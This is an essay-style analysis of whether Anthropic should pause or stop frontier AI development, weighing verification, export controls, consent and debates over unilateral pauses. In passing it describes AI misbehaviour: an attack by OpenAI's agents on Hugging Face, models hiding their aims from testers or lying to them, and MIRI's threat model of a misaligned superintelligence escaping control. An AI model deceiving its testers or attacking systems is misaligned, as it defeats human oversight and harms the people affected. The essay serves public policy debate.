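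The sum probably overstates the harm of a pause, because people would keep the models they already have. Favaro and Clark expected major changes even if capabilities froze at the level of June 2026. By then Claude Mythos Preview had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software, faster than people could fix them. In medicine, faster approval of drugs would also save time. Amodei noted in June that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulators, and he proposed ways to shorten this. Cutting two years from that process would make up for a one-year pause in the work that produces the drugs.

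The benefits are a much better argument against an open-ended halt like the one MIRI wants than against a short pause. On the same made-up figures, a twenty-year delay would lead to 400 million deaths, so it would be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of extinction by at least five percentage points. MIRI thinks the danger is far greater than that. Someone who puts the danger at two percent would have to reject a twenty-year halt but might well accept a short pause.

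### Whether people can build AI safely

Amodei thinks the danger depends on choices such as how developers build and test a model's safeguards, how carefully they train it, how well they can see what it is doing inside, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He also expects AI to be among the best defenses against carelessly built AI.

A pause could still be a good idea even if all of this is true. MIRI wants a halt until someone has solved alignment, so it presumably doesn't think the problem is impossible. To argue against a pause, Amodei needs the stronger claim that developers can work out how to build AI safely in the time they have, while they keep building. He was less confident about that in September, when he warned that models improving their own successors could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". He wants to slow down because of that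 risk, but the risk is not evidence that slowing down will be enough.

### Whether a pause is feasible

Favaro and Clark wrote the fullest account from inside Anthropic of what makes a pause hard. Detecting that a rival hasn't stopped is a lower standard than verifying that it has, but even detection is harder for AI than for other weapons or technologies. Developers train models on general-purpose equipment, so an inspector can't infer much from a country's owning it. Developers also have an enormous incentive to cheat, because one that secretly carries on while the others wait could take the lead. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes Anthropic's June proposal as "an extremely complex process of AI arms control".

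Favaro and Clark pointed to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles and inspected each other's sites. They thought that a similar regime for AI might be possible in principle, but that there might not be time to build one.

The small number of companies makes the problem more manageable. In early 2025 Amodei told Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, that three to five American companies and one Chinese company could make models at or near the frontier. There may be more now, but still far fewer than there are users of AI. In *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, josefely (2026) collected verification methods from the academic literature, including some that one country can use without the other's help. josefely agrees with Amodei that a slowdown by one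 side alone doesn't work. The post's scenario for a joint slowdown begins just after a "warning shot", an accident serious enough to frighten both governments, which suggests that political will is at least as scarce as verification technology.

The American government doesn't currently want a pause either. The News International reports that President Donald Trump rejected calls for one because it would give China an edge. So the claim that a pause is infeasible is partly a prediction about politicians, and such predictions can change faster than facts about hidden data centers, perhaps after a single bad accident.

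"Infeasible" is also a stronger word than the December post supports. If the chances of a pause are very low "but we should try", then it is a long shot, which can still be worth working hard for when the potential benefit is large. How hard Anthropic tries will be better evidence of what its leaders believe than either description.

### Pacing and export controls

Amodei proposes pacing instead of a pause, with outside evaluators to confirm that companies have taken enough time to align and safeguard each model. He thinks that if the pacing were coordinated, American companies would keep their commercial position and the United States would keep its lead.

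How much pacing differs from a pause depends on what happens when the evaluators aren't satisfied. If the company has to wait until they are, pacing amounts to a separate pause for each model, which could last a long time if the problems are hard to solve. If the company can go ahead after a set period, pacing is only a delay, as with Anthropic's new 14-day wait before it uses a model to help build the next one.

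Pacing has a practical advantage over a pause, because companies keep earning money and nobody has to negotiate a restart. But it could be harder to verify between countries. During a total halt, any huge training run is a violation. Under pacing, an inspector who found one would also need to know how much the new model improved on the last one and how much testing came in between. Embedded evaluators might find that out at Anthropic or OpenAI, but China would have to let them in, so Amodei's doubts about a verifiable pause with China also apply to verifiable pacing.

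He proposes to get around this problem with export controls. He thinks American restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China are a major reason for the American lead, and he wants them tightened. In January 2025, he wrote that DeepSeek's success made the controls "even more existentially important".

Suppose that Chinese developers need 12 months to reach today's American level, and that a chip shortage caused by export controls halves their speed. They now need 24 months, so American companies can spend up to 12 extra months on safety and still have as large a lead as they would have had without the controls. Amodei can therefore ask American companies to slow down without relying on a Chinese promise to do the same.

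But he also wants the Chinese promise. In November he called for coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and in June he wanted a coalition of democracies that could "contain and outcompete" repressive governments. Officials in Beijing could reasonably see this as a plan for China to lose, only more slowly and safely. That gives them a reason to hide what they are building and make their own chips.

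On the other hand, Washington could offer to relax the controls in return for inspections, although Amodei hasn't proposed this. Limited cooperation also seems possible while the controls are in force. Amodei praised the White House for steps toward a hotline on which the United States and China would report AI incidents to each other. Both governments evidently saw some use in talking, though a hotline is a much smaller step than letting foreign inspectors into data centers.

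### What would make Anthropic stop?

If Amodei is wrong that people can build AI safely, the safeguard is his promise to stop, which he makes in one clause in parentheses. He doesn't say what evidence would change his mind, who he means by "we", or whether stopping would mean ending all training or only the training of more capable models. Critics object that Anthropic has defined no trigger, and Favaro and Clark's own standard supports this objection. They wrote that a credible pause "has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", and Amodei's promise specifies none of these.

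In 2023, Anthropic's *Core views* pledged to "sound the alarm" if AI safety proved essentially unsolvable. It also described optimistic scenarios, in which existing safety techniques were mostly good enough, and intermediate ones, in which catastrophe was a real possibility but enough scientific work could prevent it. For a "near-pessimistic" scenario, the plan was to direct everyone's efforts toward safety research while "halting AI progress in the meantime". Anthropic published this plan for a pause two weeks before the open letter asked for one.

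The two commitments differ most in where they put the burden of proof. In 2023 Anthropic warned that the signs of a pessimistic world might be sudden and hard to spot, and that such a world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems existed. It concluded that it should always act as if it might be in a pessimistic world "unless we have sufficient evidence that we are not". Under the 2026 promise, Anthropic carries on until its leaders come to believe that AI can't be built safely. If the evidence stays unclear, Anthropic should be cautious under the 2023 commitment but can continue under the 2026 one. The evidence may well stay unclear, since Favaro and Clark allowed that people might never manage to build tools to measure whether alignment was getting better or worse.

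The older pledge had no trigger either, since it didn't specify how much evidence would be "sufficient". It included a plan to develop models beyond a certain level of capability only if they could meet safety standards, and Anthropic's first RSP followed later that year. But that test applies to individual models, so a company could pass it repeatedly without ever asking whether its overall approach would work.

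Amodei has a respectable reason for avoiding fixed rules. In a footnote to his June essay, he wrote that when Anthropic gives itself a rigid list of safety requirements, the ones that matter little can take 95% of the effort, while the list can miss some of the biggest risks. A fixed trigger for stopping could fail in the same way. But a trigger can be useful without covering everything, because Anthropic would remain free to stop for other reasons. It could commit, for instance, to stop training stronger models if two in a row hide their aims from testers and six months of work fails to fix this, and to let METR, the independent evaluator, decide when it may start again.

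Amodei's response to events so far gives a rough idea of his unstated threshold. He counts the attack by OpenAI's agents as a warning to every company and acknowledges similar, though less severe, incidents at Anthropic. He also thinks AI has begun to accelerate its own development. Within three months, these developments moved him from not getting ahead of ourselves to slowing down. Evidence clearly does affect him, but this wasn't enough to make him stop, so the trigger must be something worse.

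Anthropic's leaders also have a great deal to lose by changing their minds. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, praised Amodei as thoughtful but advised policymakers to keep "a degree of healthy skepticism", because his stake in Anthropic may affect his analysis. Lawfare wrote this before the company sold shares to the public. Even an honest person will tend to want another experiment before accepting a conclusion that would lose them a fortune, and without a trigger for a pause, they can keep asking for more experiments indefinitely.

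If Favaro and Clark are right about a single company stopping alone, even a sincere decision to stop might not achieve much. The 2023 pledge to sound the alarm could then matter more than the promise to stop, because Anthropic would have to convince its rivals and both governments to stop too. A commenter under *On the Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz's review of the January essay, wondered whether Amodei still lacked evidence that would make China stop, and how he could ever find it. Researchers could start now by asking Chinese scientists and officials what they would accept as proof.

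## Does Anthropic's own view of the danger imply that it should stop?

Dario Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that people can't build AI safely. Many critics think that what the company's leaders believe already is reason enough. Pieced together from several of them, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Anthropic's leaders think there is a sizeable chance that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, possibly one that kills everybody.
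2. By building frontier models, Anthropic contributes to that danger.
3. The people in danger haven't agreed to it.
4. It is wrong to put people in such danger without their consent.
5. It is no excuse that other companies would build the models anyway.
6. So Anthropic should stop.

A shorter argument for the same conclusion is that Anthropic should stop because the world would be safer if it did. This argument is purely about consequences, so it relies on a forecast of what OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developers would do next, not on any rule about consent. In the six-step argument, exposing people to mortal danger is wrong in itself, so the forecast matters much less. Someone can accept either argument and reject the other.

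### MIRI's version

In September 2025, MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They mean the title literally, provided the builder uses something like today's methods and understanding of AI.

Developers make a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than by writing its behavior line by line. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore say that AI is "grown", not crafted, and that its makers can't read off what it is aiming at. Training rewards good behavior, but the drives that produce this behavior may lead to something very different once the system has more options. The book's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favored people who passed on their genes, and one result was a taste for sweet, energy-rich food. Their descendants then invented calorie-free sweeteners, which satisfy that taste without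 supplying the energy.

A superintelligent system with strange aims could kill people without hating them, because they would be in its way or made of something it could use. It would also be better than they are at planning and inventing. Yudkowsky and Soares add that engineers usually learn from their failures, but that the first failure with a superintelligence would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

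Someone at Anthropic could answer that the analogy with evolution is weak. Developers can look inside an AI system and change its training partway through, and natural selection had no equivalent of either. But this difference helps only if inspection works on a system clever enough to hide its aims, and does so before the first serious failure.

If the book is right, a careful company is hardly better than a careless one, since both use the same methods. Building superintelligence would then be wrong by almost any moral standard, and no one would need to argue about consent. But Anthropic's leaders don't think the book is right, so a critic who accuses them of inconsistency has to start from their own estimate of the danger.

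Soares, MIRI's president, posted *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026) on November 19, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. He observes that the leaders of AI companies regularly admit to a sizeable chance that superintelligent machines would destroy humanity. Their excuse, he says, is that they can't stop AI development but can race more safely than their competitors. Soares asks whether that makes it moral to build something that threatens everyone's life, and whether it matters that the builders get paid billions of dollars. He says he doesn't have a confident answer.

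He is confident that anyone who takes on the responsibility of building superintelligence also takes on a greater one, "to do everything in your power to *change the circumstances*".

This claim is more modest than MIRI's usual one, which I think makes it harder for Anthropic to dismiss. If a company builds dangerous systems only because a race forces it to, it should be trying harder than anyone to end the race. Amodei can point to some efforts of this kind, such as his call for the whole industry to slow down. Nobody does everything in their power, but some of what Soares wants would require little sacrifice, and saying plainly how bad the danger is would require the least.

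Soares thinks Amodei has failed even at that. In September the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject to Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned, and insisted that Coxon wasn't mainly worried about Anthropic. Coxon disavowed this almost immediately. Soares says the closest Amodei came to an answer was that the "chance that things go wrong" was "not all that high".

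### How much danger do Anthropic's people see?

Amodei once put the chance of AI going "very, very badly" at 25%, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a translation of a report by The Information. He may have become more optimistic since then, or he may have had different outcomes in mind on the two occasions, as things can go very badly without everyone dying. But few people would call a 25% chance of disaster "not all that high", and a viewer who heard only the television answer would have got the wrong idea of his earlier estimate.

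Amodei also hedges in writing. *On the Adolescence of Technology* quotes his statement that nothing in his January essay was "intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood". This is strictly compatible with a 25% chance, which is less likely than not, but it gives readers who would rather not worry an excuse to dismiss the risk.

Some of his staff are blunter. Coxon, who had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast quantities of data, announced his resignation in a thread on X on September 8, 2026. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in public "to sound sensible", and that he had heard the same people express fear in private. He added, "No other human activity poses this level of danger."

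Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct (reproduced in Antonin, 2026, *Good people refuse to do bad things*). Hubinger personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that no such plan was clearly on track.

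Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier, and Hubinger had been his manager. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says that Hubinger is sincere about the number and that many former colleagues are "terrified" by the risks of what they are building.

These estimates are informal, and nobody can check them against past extinctions, but they are very high. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates dangerous workplaces, treats a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 as about the most that an industrial site may impose on the public. A 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year, or a hundred times that limit. Hubinger's figure is at least that high, and it applies to everyone on Earth at once. Even if he overestimates the risk tenfold, it is still at least ten times the limit.

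Amodei's reply that the odds aren't fixed is a good answer to anyone who thinks the 25% can't change, but a weaker answer to the first premise. A forecast of disaster already includes a guess about how well people will choose. Good enough choices would make the risk small, so if Amodei's estimate isn't small, he expects a fair chance that people will choose badly.

A better reply is that Hubinger was worried about superintelligence, which nobody has built yet. Someone could consistently think that today's Claude is fairly safe, that a much later system might kill everyone, and that Anthropic may keep developing AI for now as long as it stops before building such a system.

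Driving toward the edge does become dangerous if the driver can't see it, or if the car is speeding up by itself. Anthropic's warnings about recursive self-improvement describe something like the second problem. Benton also thinks Anthropic has been partly lucky to avoid an incident as severe as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. So the timing reply justifies continuing only if Anthropic knows where to stop and would be able to. Hubinger's reply is more alarming here than his percentage, because a company with no plan for superintelligence needs to stop before building it.

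### Whose risk is it?

The 25% and 10% figures are estimates for the whole world. They include the chance that OpenAI, Google or a Chinese company makes the fatal mistake, so they don't measure the risk from Anthropic alone.

Anthropic's share of the risk can be measured as net or gross. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone would be 20% without Anthropic and is 18% with it, and that 5 of those 18 percentage points come from Anthropic's own systems going wrong. Anthropic has then reduced the net risk by two percentage points, but it is responsible for a gross risk of 5%.

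Amodei defends Anthropic by its net effect on risk, which is all that matters to the argument from consequences. The six-step argument counts the risk Anthropic itself creates, without subtracting the risk it prevents elsewhere. Similarly, if a man persuades two neighbors to give up drunk driving and then drives home drunk himself, the police would be right to arrest him even though he may have made the roads safer that night.

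So the second premise is true in the gross sense unless Anthropic's own models are nearly harmless, and its leaders don't claim that future models will be. Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges existential risks even in the prospectus for its share sale.

### Consent

People who read the prospectus and bought shares chose, in some sense, to accept the risk, but nobody else was given that choice. In the same Radar Digital report, Yoshua Bengio says humanity has become a guinea pig in a large experiment. Medical researchers can't enroll people in a trial without their consent, however promising the drug is.

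On the other hand, individual consent is too strict a rule for most of life. Nobody asks each person under a flight path before an airliner takes off. If one objector could veto any risk, there would be no power stations and not many roads. "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable", a line in an October letter by Bengio, would rule out a great deal of biology if people took it literally. (The line comes in a passage on how similar Sam Altman's and Amodei's speeches to the UN Security Council were to Bengio's own.)

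Societies handle this by letting public institutions decide on everyone's behalf. An airline may fly over houses because a government has set a standard, tested the aircraft against it, and can withdraw permission. PauseAI's demands for proof of safety and democratic control fit this model well. On this view, Anthropic's problem is that nobody has given it permission. PauseAI therefore presses governments for a treaty instead of only asking companies to behave better.

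Coxon makes a similar complaint in the thread. He calls entering the "endgame" of this race a gamble that "should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (a workplace chat program).

Anthropic could reply that it has asked for a system that would grant or refuse such permission. Amodei wants a regulator that can block the release of dangerous models. He has a point, since most companies don't lobby for a regulator that could stop them. But an airline that asked for a safety agency would still be wrong to carry passengers in untested planes in the meantime. And an American agency could give permission only on behalf of Americans, while a farmer in Bangladesh would be in just as much danger and have no vote.

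Another difficulty for the consent argument, which critics tend to overlook, is that stopping also affects people who haven't agreed to it. If AI could cure cancer in ten years, a patient with cancer might accept Hubinger's odds, and a delay would take that chance away. Many people think killing someone is morally different from failing to rescue them. If they are right, the patient has a weaker complaint than someone exposed to AI's risks without consent. People who judge actions only by their results will want to count both harms.

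### "Others would do it anyway"

Amodei wrote in September that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers" and that building it too fast is reckless, so Anthropic had "sought a middle way". The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* quotes the passage.

The philosopher Bernard Williams wrote about a similar case in 1973. George, a chemist with a family to support, can't find work. A friend offers him a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a rival who has no scruples and will work much harder. If only results matter, George should obviously take the job. Williams thought this reasoning left out George's special responsibility for what he himself does, which isn't just another result to weigh with the rest.

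The comparison isn't entirely fair to Anthropic, because George's weapons would do no good to anybody, whereas AI may do a great deal. It is also too kind in one way, because George does good by being bad at his job, while Anthropic has to be very good at what it does, since by Amodei's account the company has most influence when it is at the frontier.

Every company in the race can also use the same excuse. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter published in the online publication Transformer on October 8, Bengio (2026) writes that each American company believes it must get there first because only it will deploy AI morally. If five companies each build AI because they believe they are the most responsible of the five, at least four are mistaken, and all five end up racing.

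Anthropic might be right. CA23 rejects the company's strategy but still thinks that its models are obviously better aligned than OpenAI's in everyday ways, and that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Mowshowitz points out that a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough. That seems right, so comparing Anthropic with OpenAI can't settle whether Anthropic should be building AI at all.

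If others would build equally dangerous models just as soon, Anthropic's stopping would save nobody, and the excuse would fully rebut the argument from consequences.

People who believe that some acts are wrong whatever their results usually reject the excuse that someone else would have done the same thing. The standard example is a gun seller who says that someone else would have sold the buyer the gun. Anthropic's case is different because the people it endangers are the same people it says it protects. If the company really does lower the total risk from 20% to 18%, everyone alive is a little safer, including those who never agreed to anything, and it's hard to see why they would object. With eight billion people alive, a reduction of two percentage points saves 160 million lives on average, and most philosophers who believe in moral rules allow exceptions when that much is at stake.

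One of them might object for a different reason and say, "I didn't want to choose between 18% and 20%. I wanted nobody to build it, and you helped to make that impossible." Soares's duty to change the circumstances matters most here, because the excuse is much better coming from someone who has tried hard to make it false.

It also matters how sure Anthropic is that it lowers the risk. The two-point reduction is invented, and nobody knows the real figure or even whether it is a reduction. Coxon says that trying to solve alignment at top speed requires "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available". That standard seems about right for an exception to a rule against endangering everyone. Anthropic's leaders have offered a plausible argument that they lower the risk, but it doesn't justify extraordinary confidence.

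So the six steps don't quite prove that Anthropic must stop, because the fifth premise has an exception. But they do put the burden of proof on the company. Anthropic has to show more than that it is probably making things slightly better, though that would be enough to defend an ordinary business.

### Should safety-minded employees leave?

Most people who have to act on this argument are employees. Benton describes the dilemma of safety researchers he knows: if their companies stop, less conscientious people will take their place, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm.

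Coxon asked researchers at the labs whether they should just keep working because "it's happening anyway", or call for different conditions. In a remark to *Time* that Bengio quotes, he described an "atmosphere of almost resignation", in which people try to make their own work as safe as possible even if they think there is a decent chance of everything spiraling out of control. He wasn't asking Anthropic to stop alone, and was optimistic that American labs could agree on a pace. He thought that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable.

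Bengio goes further and concludes in his letter that anyone who truly prioritizes safety should leave the companies. He argues that safety work there isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He says he doesn't judge those who stay, and grants that they have information and resources that outsiders lack.

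Bengio knows the temptation to stay, and writes that he spent years minimizing his colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He also has an interest in the matter, because he runs LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design. The letter says that LawZero, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million, lacks "time, and people like you". His advice may still be right, but it is partly an attempt to recruit.

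The obvious objection is that only the worried people would take the advice. A company that lost them would keep its computers, its customers and its less worried staff. Coxon's departure should slow Anthropic down very slightly, because Coxon made models more capable, but when a safety researcher leaves, the company loses someone who might have caught a problem or argued against a launch. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* explains why the philosopher Joe Carlsmith moved in the opposite direction. Carlsmith left a grantmaker to help design Claude's character, which is work that outsiders can criticize but can't do themselves.

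Bengio would answer that much safety work only makes release easier, so the public would lose little if that work stopped. This is probably true of only some safety work. Training a model not to embarrass customers mostly helps sales, but discovering that a model lies to its testers may delay its release, if managers listen. Employees can see better than outsiders which kind of work they are doing, and the letter would be more useful if it helped them tell the difference.

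Leaving can also do some good by itself. Antonin counted more than 115 million views of Coxon's announcement, and Amodei published his essay on pacing four days after it, although he gave other reasons for slowing down. Most departures won't get this much attention, and later ones will presumably get less than the first. Benton took a middle course by joining METR, where a safety researcher can keep working on frontier models without helping to sell them.

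### The protests

People outside the companies have made their case through protests. In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco and demanded that the company stop. In July 2026, hundreds of people gathered at OpenAI's headquarters and marched to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Hunter 2026, *Photos*).

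The next protest was on November 19, 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading. More than 100 people rallied outside its headquarters, and others protested in New York. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) reports that Coxon was there and that some protesters called on Anthropic and other companies to ban recursive self-improvement. Others worried about an AI bubble. Police arrested about four people, including Reichstadter, for blocking the front doors, according to Pho's *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (2026).

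A ban on recursive self-improvement is a narrower demand than a halt, and it addresses the fear in Favaro and Clark's June post. Anthropic could stop using its models to build their successors and still sell Claude. But it would fall behind rivals that didn't stop, so the case for even this demand depends on what they would do.

A broader coalition also responded to the share sale by signing *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which says that Anthropic warns of AI escaping human control "yet races to build it first", and that it uses "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". The signatories include Soares, PauseAI's founder Joep Meindertsma, the heads of PauseAI's global and American organizations, and several moral philosophers. One of the philosophers, Peter Railton, is known for defending the view that right and wrong depend on consequences, so the statement doesn't appeal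 only to people who believe in absolute rules.

The signatories don't ask Anthropic to stop, but call on people to "reject its reckless attempt to amass power". That wording allowed some surprising allies to sign, including Guillaume Verdon, who is best known for campaigning for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. Verdon and Soares can agree that Anthropic shouldn't have so much power, but hardly for the same reasons.

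### Does Anthropic mean what it says?

Some people conclude that Anthropic's warnings about AI are false because the company also builds it. In October 2025, after Jack Clark published an essay about his fear of AI, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that a company shapes its industry's rules to its own advantage. On this theory, Anthropic frightens legislators into passing laws that it can afford to obey but start-ups can't.

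Sacks is not the only critic. 凤凰网 reports that the chief executives of Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta have all criticized Amodei, directly or indirectly, for having too much power, being too gloomy about AI, or exaggerating the dangers of open models. Open models, which anyone can download and run, compete with Anthropic's. The critics also have commercial interests, and some of their companies sell open models or the chips that run them.

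If Sacks is right that Anthropic is pretending to hold a false belief about the danger, the first premise of the inconsistency argument is false and Anthropic has no reason of its own to stop. His charge is therefore incompatible with MIRI's, which is that Anthropic fails to act on a true belief that it actually holds, although people often make both charges at once.

Most of the evidence on sincerity is against Sacks. Coxon left about two months before his shares in Anthropic would have vested and said he had nothing more to gain from raising its valuation. He wrote that the fear inside the companies was "not a marketing stunt", and he told the *Wall Street Journal* that Anthropic's safety work was sincere. Benton notes that Hubinger had worked on these problems for almost a decade, since well before there was money in chatbots.

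Amodei's conduct also suggests that his fear of AI is sincere. 凤凰网 reports that before OpenAI trained GPT-3, his safety team there worried that the model might reach human-level intelligence, and that this worry held up a $1 billion investment from Microsoft for months. The fear turned out to be wrong, but an executive who was only pretending would have chosen one that didn't delay such a large investment. At a private meeting with investors this year, someone proposed an image campaign about AI's benefits, and Amodei refused because he said human survival was at stake.

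Sincere people can still ask for laws that benefit them, so the second half of the charge has to be checked against the laws themselves. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it is poorly suited to crushing start-ups. Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal bill is a better example for Sacks's side, because it would have overridden much state law. Mowshowitz didn't think the draft was clearly better than passing nothing.

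Ivan Vendrov, who worked at Anthropic about three years ago, writes in *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (2026) that many individuals there are wholeheartedly pursuing the good and that the company has made serious sacrifices. But he argues that an organization of thousands can't aim at anything as subtle as the good. In practice, Vendrov thinks, it gathers power as long as this doesn't make it look like the bad guys, or at least worse than Altman. In his account, the most important audience for this image is the employees themselves. They want to see themselves as good, so they sincerely believe they are, but that belief shifts to suit whatever the company needs.

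This explanation fits the facts better than Sacks's theory, and it should worry Anthropic more. Sincere people who think of themselves as the responsible adults might not notice when their warnings had stopped matching the company's conduct, whereas a cynic would know.

It's risky to infer what people believe from how drastically they act. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) finds a similar gap among safety advocates, who talk about the apocalypse far more readily than they consider drastic measures. Few people would conclude that the protesters holding signs on Howard Street were secretly relaxed about AI. They have jobs and families, doubt that a barricade would help, and find it hard to live every day as though the world might end. Much the same is probably true of Anthropic's employees, although their work is part of what the protesters fear.

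## What would happen if Anthropic stopped alone?

Scott Alexander's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary dialogue on his blog Astral Codex Ten, makes fun of people who confuse a coordinated pause with a unilateral one. A supporter keeps proposing that the United States and China stop training new models together, and an opponent keeps answering that China would race ahead while America paused. The supporter gets exasperated because the opponent never raises the good objections to a joint pause (China might refuse, or agree and then secretly cheat).

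But some people do want Anthropic to stop whatever anybody else does, and in autumn 2026 Alexander was arguing with them. The company could:

- stop alone for good;
- stop alone for a limited time, and start again if nobody follows;
- promise to stop if its rivals do;
- keep building while it presses for an international agreement.

Anthropic is doing the last of these. In June it came close to the third, and said that stopping alone would achieve much less.

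If Anthropic stopped developing new models for good, much of its contribution to the race would probably move elsewhere. Claude would still work, but customers would gradually switch to better models, and OpenAI and Google would spend the revenue on training. Researchers who wanted to keep building would seek jobs at those companies, and cloud providers would rent the computers Anthropic had used to someone else. Some of the contribution would be lost because teams take time to rebuild. A rival with one fewer competitor close behind might also test its models a little longer.

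The better argument for stopping is that it would frighten people. *Anthropic’s Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History*, a short story by the LessWrong writer Ruby, imagines Anthropic halting a training run while investors value it at $380 billion. In the story, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body whose members own no shares, both approve the halt. Outsiders would have reason to take the warning seriously, because few companies would give up that much to make a point. Anthropic was worth more than four times as much by the close of its first day on the stock market, so a halt would now cost even more.

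If Anthropic stopped alone, governments might react sensibly, or investors might decide that its new model had been a disappointment and that safety was an excuse. The researcher David Manheim thought a halt by one company or country wouldn't be credible without assurances. In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that "not credible" was too strong. He called a voluntary, temporary moratorium "an obviously good idea", but didn't expect it to improve humanity's chances much on its own.

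### "Against SURA"

In *Against SURA*, published on October 31, Alexander (2026) calls stopping alone "SURA", short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". He takes its supporters to believe that safety-minded companies must stop even if the race would go on without them, that their worried employees must quit, including those who work on alignment, and that a worried country must restrict AI even if China carries on. His main complaint is that SURA's supporters have "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

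Alexander's Plan A is a global pause, preferably lasting decades, in which researchers work on alignment or on making humans more intelligent. If there is no global pause, his Plan C is for the leading companies, provided they take alignment seriously, to agree to pause among themselves for as long as their joint lead over the next company lasts. They would spend that time on alignment research, helped by nearly superintelligent models, and release the result just before a less careful company overtakes them. Alexander calls this plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one for that situation.

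He thinks the safety community should work as hard as it can for Plan A and keep Plan C ready. He says SURA sacrifices Plan C for at most a tiny improvement in the odds of Plan A.

Some invented numbers make the trade clearer. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a global pause, that humanity survives with 90% probability if it gets one, and that Plan C works half the time. The overall chance of survival is then

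0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.50 = 54%.

Suppose that safety-minded companies stop and their staff quit, which cuts Plan C's chance of working from 50% to 45%. To break even, SURA has to raise the chance of a global pause from 10% to 20%, which is a large increase for a few resignations to produce. But if Plan C had only a 5% chance and SURA cut this to 4.5%, the chance of a pause would have to rise only from 10% to about 10.5%. So people who agree about how politicians would react can still disagree about SURA because they disagree about how likely Plan C is to work.

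Two bloggers answered on November 2. The economics writer Nicholas Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sided with Alexander. Decker thinks companies can reduce the risk by monitoring their models more closely during training and by delaying when something looks dangerous, but that they can afford this only with a lead over the companies behind them. If the leaders paused now, the laggards would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everybody within three years, which makes an immediate stop look premature. (The AI start-up Mechanize sponsored the post. Decker says his views are independent of the sponsorship.)

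Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, presumes that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have "a damn good reason" not to. He grants what he considers Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause is the best outcome but probably won't happen, so many of the futures in which humanity survives depend on Plan C. But he disputes that the plans conflict. He accepts that Plan C would suffer if every careful person left every leading company, but argues that this and doing nothing are not the only options. He expects reasonable amounts of stopping and warning to help even Plan C, though he is unsure.

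He seems right that most of the activities on Alexander's list help both plans. A politician who understands the danger can help secure a treaty, or help make companies slow down without one. Resignations can evidently get attention too. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, note that just after Coxon's resignation in September, several industry leaders said AI should slow down. It is harder to guess whether a whole company leaving the race would have a proportionally larger effect, because an employee who resigns can go to work for METR and a company can't.

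### Irving's limited pause

Geoffrey Irving, who used to work on AI safety at OpenAI and DeepMind, replied on November 3 with *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026). He accuses Alexander of attacking the weakest version of a unilateral pause and admitting this deep in his own post. In Irving's version, a frontier company announces that it has stopped training frontier models, and perhaps also stopped running smaller capabilities experiments. It moves the affected staff to alignment and products instead of firing them. If nobody else pauses, it starts training again.

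This answers Alexander's main complaint, because the company has a plan if the race continues. It keeps its researchers and revenue and gets some alignment work done. Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), which he wrote in a personal capacity while working at Anthropic, lists three things that make AI development safer: learning how to build each new level of capability safely, measuring how risky it is, and holding back when necessary. A pause without the reassigned staff would provide only the third.

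Anthropic would still lose part of its lead, as it already did once when it held back Mythos. Plan C relies on using up lead time, so if Irving's pause failed, it would leave Plan C somewhat worse off, though much less so than a permanent stop would.

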